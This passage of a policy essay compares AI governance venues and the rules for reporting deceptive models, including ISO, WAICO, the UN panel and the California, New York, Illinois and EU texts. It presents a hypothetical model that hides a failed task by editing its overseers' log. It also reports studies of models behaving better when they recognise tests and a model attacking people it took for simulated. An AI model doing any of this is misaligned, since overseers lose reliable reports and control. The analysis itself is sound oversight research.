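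The theory also works only if the certifier can recognise quality. Brundage (2026) writes in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. Alignment is even harder to judge, because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. If a certifier can't tell good models from bad ones and passes 80 per cent of them at random, expected quality after a pass stays at 0.5. Buyers who understood this would refuse to buy, but those who thought the certificate required quality of at least 0.2 would buy, and might not discover their mistake until something went wrong.

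ISO/IEC 42001 avoids part of this difficulty by certifying whether a company has procedures and follows them, which auditors can observe. The certificate indicates safety only to the extent that well-managed companies build safer models, and nobody has yet shown how strong that connection is among frontier developers. It also can't help a customer choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, since all three have one.

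This evidence does not prove that developers chose these two venues for being lenient. The people Ema and colleagues interviewed gave other reasons for filing with the OECD, including recognition from international bodies, influence on future regulation and clearer contracts with business customers. Developers that hold a certificate and file a report can also submit their models to government testers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The certificate and the report become a problem when a buyer or a legislature accepts them in place of government testing.

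### Microsoft's document format at Ecma and ISO

The fight over Microsoft's document format shows what a friendly standards body can and can't do for a company. In 2005 Massachusetts decided that state agencies should save documents in open formats, which initially excluded Microsoft's. IBM and Sun Microsystems supported the main alternative, OpenDocument, which came from an industry consortium called OASIS. ISO and IEC approved OpenDocument as an international standard in 2006.

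In late 2005 Microsoft took its own document format, Office Open XML, to Ecma International, a Geneva-based association made up largely of technology companies, rather than work on OpenDocument at OASIS. The Ecma committee had to write a standard fully compatible with the format Microsoft had submitted, so the outcome was hardly in doubt. Ecma's members approved the standard in December 2006 by 20 votes to 1, with IBM against. Ecma's approval was enough for Massachusetts, which added the standard to its list of acceptable formats in August 2007.

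Other governments gave more weight to ISO and IEC. Ecma had the right to submit finished standards to them on a fast track, which skips the usual drafting in committee and goes almost directly to a vote of the national standards bodies. They had five months to examine a text of more than 6,000 pages. ISO's two usual voting tests applied, and the format failed both before passing on the second attempt:

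| Vote | Participating members in favour (at least two-thirds needed) | Votes against, all members (at most a quarter allowed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | 17 of 32 (53%) | 18 of 69 (26%) | Failed |
| March 2008 | 24 of 32 (75%) | 10 of 71 (14%) | Passed |

The national bodies had sent in some 3,500 comments with their first votes. In February 2008, delegates met in Geneva for five days to resolve the comments. They discussed only a small share individually and voted on most of the rest together. National bodies then had 30 days to change their votes.

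Microsoft's opponents accused it of packing national committees with business partners. The best-documented case is Sweden, where several companies joined the committee shortly before it voted for the standard. The Swedish standards body annulled the result because one company had voted more than once. Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered partners marketing support in return for joining, and said this breached its policy. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela later appealed against the international result, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals and published the standard in November 2008.

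Microsoft got the ISO approval it wanted, but had to concede more than Ecma had required. The final text separated a cleaner "strict" version of the format from a "transitional" one that kept features of older Microsoft files. In 2009 the company also added support for OpenDocument to Office. But Office could not save files in the strict version until the 2013 edition, and transitional remained the default. Governments had wanted one open format, but there were now two international standards for the same job.

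AI companies could use a similar route. Under the ISO/IEC directives, a category A liaison of a committee can still propose an existing standard for an enquiry vote. MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, has that status at SC 42. The developers' planned Standards Authority could apply for the same status if it is a non-profit, and then ask national bodies to vote on a test method that its founders have already written.

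## The United Nations and the Shanghai-based AI organisation

Companies have no vote at ISO, so Microsoft went through Ecma. Governments have more options because they can found their own organisations and their national standards bodies vote at ISO. On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). About two weeks earlier, the United Nations had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. By December, Britain was preparing a set of international principles.

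Governments compete over these venues, even though none of them can fine a developer, because the host of a discussion can influence which definitions and test methods less experienced countries adopt. Those countries can also vote at ISO and at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

### How WAICO came about

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). Li complained that AI governance was fragmented and called on countries to coordinate their policies and standards (Pandaily, *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*). Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines (Outlook Business, *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). In November 2025 President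 Xi Jinping told leaders of the Pacific Rim economies that the organisation should encourage cooperation on governance rules and technological standards (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

No country had publicly committed itself to joining before the ceremony, Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, noted. Eight more countries signed within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members:

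- 16 in Asia, where SESEC counts Russia, including Indonesia, Pakistan, Iran and Vietnam;
- 13 in Africa, including Ethiopia, Kenya and South Africa;
- five in Latin America and the Caribbean, including Brazil and Cuba;
- three in Europe, namely Belarus, Serbia and Georgia.

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes all 29 original signatories as countries of the Global South, a loose term for the developing world, although Russia, Belarus and Serbia fit it poorly. No major Western democracy signed, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. India also decided not to join, as Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* notes. According to a Chinese estimate that SESEC cites, the members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population, but much of that is from China and Russia.

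The organisation is still being set up. China's legislature ratified the agreement in November 2026, and the foreign ministry said that China was taking the lead in ratifying it and that the organisation now had 38 founding members (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*).

### What WAICO may do

SESEC reports that, under the founding agreement, a Council makes decisions and a Secretariat does the day-to-day work. The Council can admit observers and create subsidiary bodies and working groups. Any state can join the organisation. Its three priorities are to train people and share technology, to match countries that need AI systems with suppliers, and to support the UN's work on AI.

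Those priorities do not include technical standards, but a publication by the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of mostly post-Soviet states, does. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards and making systems interoperable among WAICO's main functions. Six RCC members had signed the agreement the day before. Together with Ma's and Xi's statements, this makes it likely that a WAICO working group could draft standards, though harmonising can also mean something more modest, such as persuading members to adopt the same ISO text.

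Neither account describes a power to make a standard binding on member states or companies. A WAICO test method would therefore need a national law or a government purchasing rule to make it binding, as an ISO standard does.

World trade law might give such a standard extra weight. Under the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a body counts as international only if its membership is open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. WAICO might meet that condition because its membership is open. A country that based its AI regulations on a WAICO text could then argue that it was following an international standard. Its opponents could answer that WTO judges also look for recognised activity in standardisation, which a new organisation lacks. China has not announced any plan to use WAICO this way.

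Standards may also spread without any document. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies, argues in the institute's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that the organisation's members may absorb Chinese norms along with Chinese models and infrastructure. Chinese developers release many of their models as open weights, which anyone can download and modify. According to a press report that Chatham House cites, users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models almost a billion times. A ministry that builds its services on such a model will probably use the safety tools that work with it.

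That influence depends on China continuing to export its models. In October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne. The proposal would exempt technology already public through open-source releases and simplify licensing for new open-source exports.

### Guterres at the ceremony

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing in Shanghai. The next day he called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023, and said that every nation needed a seat at the table (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). Yet Caixin Global (2026) described WAICO as operating outside the UN system.

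China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Many organisations claim to follow the Charter, but to become a UN specialised agency, as the ITU is, an organisation has to negotiate a formal agreement with the UN's Economic and Social Council. Guterres's presence gave WAICO prestige but not that status. An organisation can be independent of the UN without being weak. The United States used the WTO, which isn't a UN agency, to get the patent rules it could not get from WIPO.

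### The panel and the Dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, the basis for the UN's own AI venues. The resolution created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The panel assesses existing research and writes a yearly report that must be relevant to policy but "non-prescriptive". It could report how often models deceive their testers in published experiments, but could not recommend that governments ban such models. The resolution also excludes military uses of AI.

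The Global Dialogue is the political half of the arrangement. Governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups meet once a year to discuss the panel's findings and compare their policies. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the resolution schedules the second for New York in 2027.

The participants in Geneva discussed the United Nations panel's preliminary report (2026). In its summary, the panel promises an analysis without undue optimism or pessimism and calls AI's potential benefits enormous. More detailed assessments are to follow, according to *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao et al., 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai. Yao et al. see the two bodies as part of a broader consolidation around the UN, which also made its Internet Governance Forum permanent in December 2025.

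A yearly report will always describe models that developers have since replaced, but it could still help a standards committee that needs an agreed account of the evidence before it can set a pass mark. Its value will depend on whether developers give the panel unpublished test results, which the resolution doesn't require them to do.

### American objections

Under President Biden, the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed without a vote in March 2024. The Trump administration changed course. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House complained that too many efforts at the UN, the OECD, the ITU and similar bodies had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct at odds with American values. It added that Chinese companies had influenced some of these efforts to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

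In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Associated Press reported that the American representative called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate.

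The United States had already cast the only opposing vote in April 2025, when the UN's commission on science and technology approved a draft resolution on digital cooperation by 33 votes to one, according to Digital Watch, a site that follows digital diplomacy. The Economic and Social Council later adopted the text by consensus, so the United States did not maintain its opposition.

The resolution forbids the panel to prescribe anything, which is hard to reconcile with the charge of "overreach". The objection makes more sense as a worry that governments could later cite the panel's findings in other negotiations, as they cited the World Health Organization on medicines at the WTO. But refusing to support the panel doesn't stop other countries from citing it, and it leaves the United States with less influence over the findings they cite.

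### China at the ITU and ISO

American complaints about facial recognition refer to proposals made at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The Financial Times reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards there for facial recognition and other surveillance technology. The ITU suits such proposals because governments have the decisive role there, and because many developing countries without large standards bodies adopt its recommendations as policy.

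Chinese proposals at the ITU don't always succeed. In 2019 Huawei and its partners asked the agency to start redesigning the internet's basic protocols, a project they called "New IP". Western governments and the engineers who maintain the existing protocols objected, and the proposal did not become an ITU standard. China also doesn't control the agency. A Chinese official, Zhao Houlin, led it until the end of 2022, and an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, has led it since.

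Chinese experts make up about an eighth of those registered with SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, but China has only one vote. Neither this figure nor the two ITU cases shows how often Chinese proposals succeed. Measuring that would require tracing each proposal to publication or rejection. The resulting rate could still mislead, because a proposal that passed after heavy rewriting would count the same as one that passed intact.

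China's official plans don't suggest that it is leaving these bodies. Its July 2025 action plan supports work through the ITU, ISO and IEC. According to ANSI (2025), the plan emphasises standards for computing power and for AI's use of energy and water. These subjects matter to companies that sell data centres, but have little to do with whether a model obeys its developer.

Even if WAICO publishes no standards, it could make China more effective at ISO. Countries outside SC 42 can help vote down its drafts, so WAICO members that agreed a position beforehand could defeat a draft or help to pass one. Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 told CEIAS that WAICO could make China's approach seem normal to its members, who would then promote it in more influential venues. Blablová similarly expects WAICO to give China a lasting group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Both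 are forecasts, and WAICO's members are not yet known to have voted as a bloc on any AI standard.

### Other bids for the international venue

In a September 2026 statement, the EU and 21 countries called for international oversight of frontier AI but set no date for creating a body to provide it.

On 30 November British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

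The G20's advantage over both WAICO and the institute network is that it includes the United States, China, India and the EU. Five of its members (China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa) also belong to WAICO. In 2019, G20 leaders endorsed AI principles drawn from the OECD's. But the G20 works by consensus, so the most reluctant large country will limit what the compact can contain, and G20 declarations aren't binding.

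Human control is probably the easiest principle to agree on, but it is among the hardest to define. Li Qiang used the phrase when he proposed WAICO. Chatham House argues that in China it effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, while a British regulator might mean that an engineer can shut a model down. All the G20's members could endorse human control and still disagree about who must exercise it.

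The Digital Cooperation Organization, a smaller intergovernmental body based in Riyadh, may produce a treaty. Its secretary-general said in February 2026 that members were starting negotiations (Cyprus Mail (2026)). Unlike the other bids, a treaty would bind the states that ratified it, but none of the leading American or Chinese developers is based in a member country.

### Rival institutions or additional ones

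Morse and Keohane expect a group to found a rival institution after it has tried and failed to change an existing one. They also expect the new body's rules to conflict with the old ones, since repeating another organisation's work doesn't challenge it.

| Case | Sponsor's complaint | Had the sponsor lost elsewhere? | Relation to existing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Governance is fragmented and a few countries dominate it | Outside the OECD, the G7 and the institute network, but not outvoted at the UN | Overlaps with UN training and dialogue; no rules yet |
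| American opposition to the UN panel | UN overreach, regulation and Chinese influence | Yes, by 117 votes to 2 and by 33 to 1 | Rejects the process and relies on domestic testing |
| Statement by the EU and 21 countries | Frontier AI lacks international oversight | No known defeat | Adds a demand but no rule |
| Manchester Compact | Humans could lose control of AI | No known defeat | Overlaps with existing duties on incidents and audits; no text yet |

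China was dissatisfied at being excluded from groups such as the institute network. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023 but was not among the network's ten founders. It had more success at the UN, where the General Assembly adopted without a vote China's July 2024 resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. China therefore had little reason to leave the UN, and it has stayed while adding an organisation that it hosts and leads.

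Three of the four questions about strategy have fairly clear answers. China had other venues, could expect more influence in one it founded, and said publicly that it wanted to shape rules and standards. But WAICO is not known to have led the UN, ISO or any other body to change its approach. Unless WAICO adopts a standard that contradicts theirs, it is at most an early stage of regime shifting and not yet strategic inconsistency.

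American conduct fits the first half of the theory better than China's. The United States was clearly outvoted, and it has put its effort into a testing centre it controls. But it has not founded a rival international body, and the votes it lost created no obligation it needed to escape.

### Wider membership and weaker duties

The best argument for WAICO is that existing venues leave most countries out. The institute network has ten members, and Kenya is the only one that has also joined WAICO. Most other WAICO members have no seat in a forum where governments compare methods for testing frontier models, although their citizens use the same models. Open weights make this more serious because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, so the country where someone runs it has to be able to test it.

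WAICO might also improve Chinese models. Blablová points to studies in which users could get round the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones, a practice known as jailbreaking. An organisation whose members rely on Chinese models could press for better testing, and Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to listen.

So far the promised help is small. China has offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Even if the places were split equally among WAICO's members alone, each would get fewer than 30 a year, and China has not said how many will cover safety testing.

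Critics reply that each new venue makes it easier to avoid commitments in the others. A government that dislikes a question in Geneva can say it is discussing the matter in Shanghai, which is Drezner's argument about states that answer one agreement with another. Small ministries also have to divide a few experts among more meetings. China has accepted part of this reasoning. Yao et al. note that leaders of the BRICS countries, including China, issued a declaration rejecting fragmentation and duplication in AI governance and calling for the UN to remain central. The declaration came in July 2025, the same month Li proposed WAICO. WAICO's training programmes and policy exchanges overlap with the UN's, though China can answer that WAICO supports the UN.

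Britain's plan could also postpone obligations. Business Quarter reported that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. If the G20 talks are prolonged, binding rules for British developers will arrive later than they would have without the compact.

Few of WAICO's members have binding rules for frontier developers, so the new organisation has few existing duties to weaken. Serbia and Georgia could become exceptions, because both are candidates to join the EU and accession would require them to apply the AI Act. If WAICO adopted a test method that conflicted with a harmonised European standard, they would be among the first governments that had to choose between the two.

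## One alignment requirement followed through the venues

A clash between a WAICO test method and a European standard is still hypothetical, but existing texts already differ on deceptive models. Eight texts bear on whether a developer has to look for and report cases where its model hides something from it or escapes its control: the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the California, New York and Illinois laws, China's AI Safety Governance Framework, ISO/IEC 42001, the institute network's guidance on testing and the Joint Commitment.

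### What the eight texts require

California's definition is the most precise. In SB 53 the California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The exception is a model that deceives its developer, which can count as an incident even if nobody is hurt. Four conditions apply:

1. The model uses deceptive techniques against its developer.
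2. It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
3. This happens "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
4. The way it happens shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last condition is hard to meet. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of the ways the law lists, which include a model evading its developer's control.

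Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York aligned some key definitions with California's. But New York set a 72-hour reporting deadline instead of California's 15 days. It originally defined a large developer by computing power but switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Illinois also covers deception of the developer. None of the three states prescribes a test for such deception, so developers choose their own.

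The European code requires more testing. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must assess for every model with systemic risk. The code describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception as a possible source. Signatories must use state-of-the-art evaluations, which can cover a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. They must also reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers, such as by deliberately underperforming. Independent outside evaluators normally take part, but a developer can skip this step if it can't find qualified ones or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe.

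The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the kind of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day deadline covers a model copying its own weights (the numbers it learned in training) to somewhere outside the developer's control.

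China's framework is guidance, first published by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, in September 2024. A second version followed a year later under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration. It gives more attention to loss of control and recommends that people keep the final say over AI systems and be able to stop them in an emergency. It has no computing or revenue threshold and no pass mark for deception. Chinese law does require a security assessment before a company offers generative AI to the public, but the assessment focuses on the model's output, such as politically forbidden or discriminatory content.

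| Text | Behaviour it covers | Who has to follow it | Test demanded | Who sees the result | Reporting deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety chapter | Loss of control, with deception as a possible source | Signatories with systemic-risk models (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | State-of-the-art evaluations, usually with outside evaluators | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the AI Act, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
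| California, SB 53 | Deceiving the developer to subvert controls, under the four conditions above | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Developer's own choice | Office of Emergency Services; the public gets summaries of risk assessments | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Close to California's | Same thresholds | Developer's own choice | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
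| Illinois, SB 315 | Also covers deceiving the developer | Same thresholds | Developer's own choice; yearly audit from 2028 | The state and the auditor; the public gets a redacted audit report | More than 24 hours for ordinary incidents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's framework | Loss of control, in general terms | No threshold; voluntary | No set test | No named recipient | None | None |
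| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any AI risk the company identifies | Organisations that want a certificate | Company's own procedures | The certifier | None | Loss of the certificate |
| Institute network's guidance | A model writing that it thinks it is in a test; tests of deceptive tendencies are excluded | Independent evaluators; voluntary | Automated tests of ability | Readers of the evaluator's report | None | None |
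| Joint Commitment | "Alignment", undefined, and unintended hacking | Six signatories | Company's own monitoring, checked by an auditor | Internal team, auditor and board committee | None | None |

### A hidden failure in January 2027

Suppose an American developer exceeds both state thresholds, has signed the European code and the Joint Commitment, and holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. On Monday 11 January 2027, its engineers investigate an odd internal test result. The model had failed to repair a program and then edited the log its overseers read, so that it showed a success. The incident harmed nobody outside the company.

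Whether the developer must report this to California depends first on what the test was for. If the engineers built it to see whether the model would conceal a failure, the law excludes the incident from reporting. If they were measuring programming skill, the exclusion doesn't seem to apply, because they hadn't designed the test to draw out deception. The exclusion is reasonable, because without it the developer that looked hardest for deception would file the most reports and appear to have the most dangerous models. But it also gives companies a reason to describe their tests broadly, so that deception they didn't expect counts as something they were looking for.

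The developer must then decide whether the edited log shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. One false entry about a broken program probably doesn't. The case would be stronger if the log were the company's main safeguard against the model copying its own weights, because the model would have shown that it could evade it. The law leaves this first judgement to the developer, which would rather not file a report.

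If all four conditions are met, the developer must file the report with the Office of Emergency Services by 26 January, 15 days after the discovery. The developer only has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved internal use. The office must review the report, and the Attorney General can sue a developer that fails to file. SB 53 doesn't let either of them order the developer to retrain the model or stop using it.

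If the event falls short of the definition, California may still learn of it indirectly. The developer might include the edited log in one of its regular summaries of risks from internal use, if it thought the log relevant. An employee responsible for assessing such risks could also go to the Attorney General, but the law protects that employee only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial or that the company has broken the law.

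New York's deadline is shorter but may start later. A memo accompanying Governor Kathy Hochul's signing of the original act said the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). On that reading, a developer that determined this on 14 January would have to report by 17 January, nine days before California's deadline. If it took until 29 January to decide, its New York report would be due on 1 February, after California's deadline. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer could argue that it had discovered only an odd log entry on 11 January.

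A New York report has the same contents as a California one, according to IRMI, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. But the act may not cover the event, because lawmakers narrowed it to frontier models developed or operated in the state, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If the developer trained and tested an unreleased model only in San Francisco, it could argue that it doesn't have to report to New York. Lawmakers also dropped the act's whistleblower protections, so an employee who disagreed would have to rely on other laws.

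Illinois's duty to report incidents will have been in force for ten days by then. The developer must judge the event separately under the Illinois act, because a report to California doesn't count in Illinois. The first compulsory audit, which might uncover a missing report, is a year away.

In Europe the edited log isn't a serious incident, because it caused none of the listed harms. But a signatory should take it into account in its risk assessment as evidence about the model's tendencies. If the model is unreleased, the AI Office would normally learn of the edited log from the report the developer submits when it puts the model on the market. If a version is already on sale in the EU and the finding undermines the developer's earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable, the developer has to update that report. The AI Office has the strongest powers of any authority here, but it can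 hardly use them if it doesn't know about the event.

Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases. For this event, the American state laws come closer to that than the European code does. A developer may have to report the event to California within 15 days, but need not report it to the EU until the model goes on sale.

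No other text requires the event to be reported to a public authority. Under the Joint Commitment, the developer's new monitoring team should examine it and the outside auditor may learn of it, but the board committee that receives their reports need not meet for its first review until 31 January. An ISO auditor might see the record at the next yearly visit and would mainly check whether staff had followed the company's procedure. The network's guidance creates no duty to report, though a developer could voluntarily tell a national institute under a testing agreement. China's framework would not require a report even from a Chinese company. Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents can require a report within hours, but they apply to events that cause damage.

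### Four ways enforcement can weaken

California can count a harmless deception like the edited log as an incident, while European rules require harm. Definitions differ even within SB 53. Its reporting rules cover stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, while its whistleblower rules also cover theft that leads to property damage. An employee could therefore report as a critical safety incident a theft that the company had no duty to report. The World Internet Conference, whose contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, defines an AI incident by consequences such as injury or property loss, which would also exclude the edited log.

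The texts clearly differ in these ways, but no public case shows a developer avoiding a report because of the differences. Such a case would be hard to find because California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its Office of Emergency Services only has to publish anonymised annual totals, starting in 2027.

Developers can also choose who examines their models. Anthropic chose who examined Mythos 5.1, signatories of the Joint Commitment hire their own auditors, and companies pick their ISO certifiers. It is unknown whether any developer has obtained a milder verdict on deception this way, because no two evaluators have published comparable results on the same model under the same conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation points to a related gap in SB 53, which has no systematic way of checking compliance. The group expects enforcement to depend on press reports,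 whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

The separation of evidence is also well documented. California may pass an incident report to its legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". Foreign regulators aren't on the list, and it is unclear whether another state's agency would qualify. The White House has stopped the US testing centre from publishing its evaluations, so California can't compare a developer's account with the federal results unless somebody shares them. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, though California makes them keep the unredacted versions for five years.

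Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how a model fooled its monitoring could help someone build another model that does the same. But the secrecy would do less damage if authorities could exchange reports in confidence, and few countries have arrangements for that. Of the 24 countries the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable mechanisms for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The edited log would count as a near miss. There is no evidence so far that a regulator missed a violation because another authority held the evidence.

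Nobody is known to have escaped liability for a deceptive model by arguing that they had complied with another venue's rules. Some state laws provide a legal means to try, including Texas's defence for companies that follow NIST's framework and Illinois's deference clause. OpenAI sought a broader provision from California in 2025.

Duball reports that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law, and cites SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying the model acted autonomously. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, but the case shows that private plaintiffs will try to use the law in other ways. Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its planned public share sale that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits" could have real-world consequences and expose it to unpredictable claims.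 A developer that expects such claims has a reason to be careful even where no regulator oversees it.

### The case for leaving the rules as they are

A global developer can write one procedure instead of eight, using the broadest definition and the shortest deadline, and apply it everywhere. In the example, its engineers would treat any deception of overseers as a possible incident, reach a decision quickly and send a report within 72 hours to every authority that might want one. That costs far less than paying lawyers to decide which events must be reported to which state, and it removes the risk of deciding wrongly. Developers already publish one system card for all their markets. If they handled incidents the same way, the strictest legislature would in effect set the rule for the others.

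Overlapping rules also cover cases that a single text would miss. Suppose the model had copied its weights to an outside server and nobody was hurt. Europe would require a report within five days. California's rule on stolen weights would not apply because it requires death or injury, but its rule on deception might apply if the model had tricked its monitors. Europe is therefore stricter about the escaped weights, while California is stricter about the edited log. A treaty that applied either definition everywhere would have lost one of the two reports, and a compromise between them might have lost both.

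No one knows yet which definition is best. If governments had agreed in 2024 on one test for deception, developers would now be training models that pass it, and changing it would take another round of negotiations. Competing rules let regulators learn which deadlines produce useful reports and which produce hasty ones. The first comparison between California and New York may be possible in 2028, after both laws have been in force for a year.

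These are good arguments, and on deadlines I think they would succeed if developers behaved as described. The evidence that they do is mixed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about eight promises made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 52 per cent overall and 17 per cent on protecting model weights. A company may protect its weights well and say little about it, but the low scores do suggest that some companies will not volunteer to follow the strictest text available, particularly where that text is a promise with no penalty for breaking it.

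Following the strictest rule doesn't solve every problem either. A developer can meet the shortest of three deadlines, but it can't give regulators access to test results that the US government has classified. Duplication helps only if the overlapping authorities ask independent questions. California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, so an event that falls outside one state's definition will probably fall outside all three. The European code is a more useful second check because it started from a different list of harms.

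### Why deception is harder to test than product safety

A language model may behave differently when it is being watched, and one model's test results may not predict the next one's. A laboratory that loads a ladder until it bends has neither problem, because the ladder doesn't react to being watched and the next one off the production line will bend at about the same load.

Volkswagen's diesel cars carried software that detected laboratory emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during the test. American researchers discovered the difference in emissions when they measured cars on the road, and the EU later added road tests to its approval process. Because Volkswagen's engineers had written the software, investigators could find it and prosecutors could ask who had ordered it. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, which leaves no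 line of code for investigators to find.

A model's belief that it is being tested can make it look safer than it is, or make it act more dangerously. In 2025, OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research trained models to avoid covert behaviour and saw much less of it in later tests, but the models also reasoned more often that they were being tested, which explained part of the improvement. Anthropic's researchers found that year that a model misbehaved more often when they suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. In 2026, the British institute found the opposite problem with Mythos 5, which attacked real people after reasoning that they were part of a simulation.

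A small calculation shows what this does to a pass mark. Suppose a model hides its failures in 5 per cent of ordinary tasks. It recognises 80 per cent of tests and always behaves honestly in those. The rate that testers can expect to measure is

0.05 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.01, or 1 per cent.

This model would pass under a rule that allowed up to 2 per cent, although its true rate is 5 per cent. Testers could also miss the deception by doing too few runs. If the runs are independent, the chance that none of them contains deception is about 37 per cent for 100 runs (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 5 per cent for 300. More runs will bring the measured rate closer to 1 per cent, not to the true 5 per cent, because the error comes from the model recognising the test rather than from chance. To correct for it, testers would need to know how often the model recognises a test, which the institute network still treats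 as an open question.

Evaluators can also disagree about whether a model made a mistake or deceived its overseers. A model may falsely report success because it misread an error message, or it may edit the log to hide the error and then make the same report. The second case is deception, at least under California's wording, which depends on whether the model acted to subvert monitoring. To tell the cases apart, someone has to read the model's reasoning, which may be incomplete or misleading, or examine its internal workings. Two competent evaluators could label the same transcript differently, and a developer free to choose between the labels would prefer to call it a mistake.

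Even a correct result may not last. Nannini and colleagues say that reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks, can create a risk that the model will evade human oversight. They conclude that high-risk AI agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently satisfy the AI Act's essential requirements. They also cite a warning from the Future Society, a think tank, that the European standards now in preparation will probably not fully address the risks from agents. Governments' scientific advisers still consider the matter unfinished. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a subject needing research.

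This explains why none of the eight texts sets a maximum rate of deception. The state laws and the European code instead require developers to assess the risk, describe what they did and report certain events. Legislators can write such duties today, and these duties produce records that researchers can use later. But an authority receives the developer's own account of its model and usually has no measurement to check it against.

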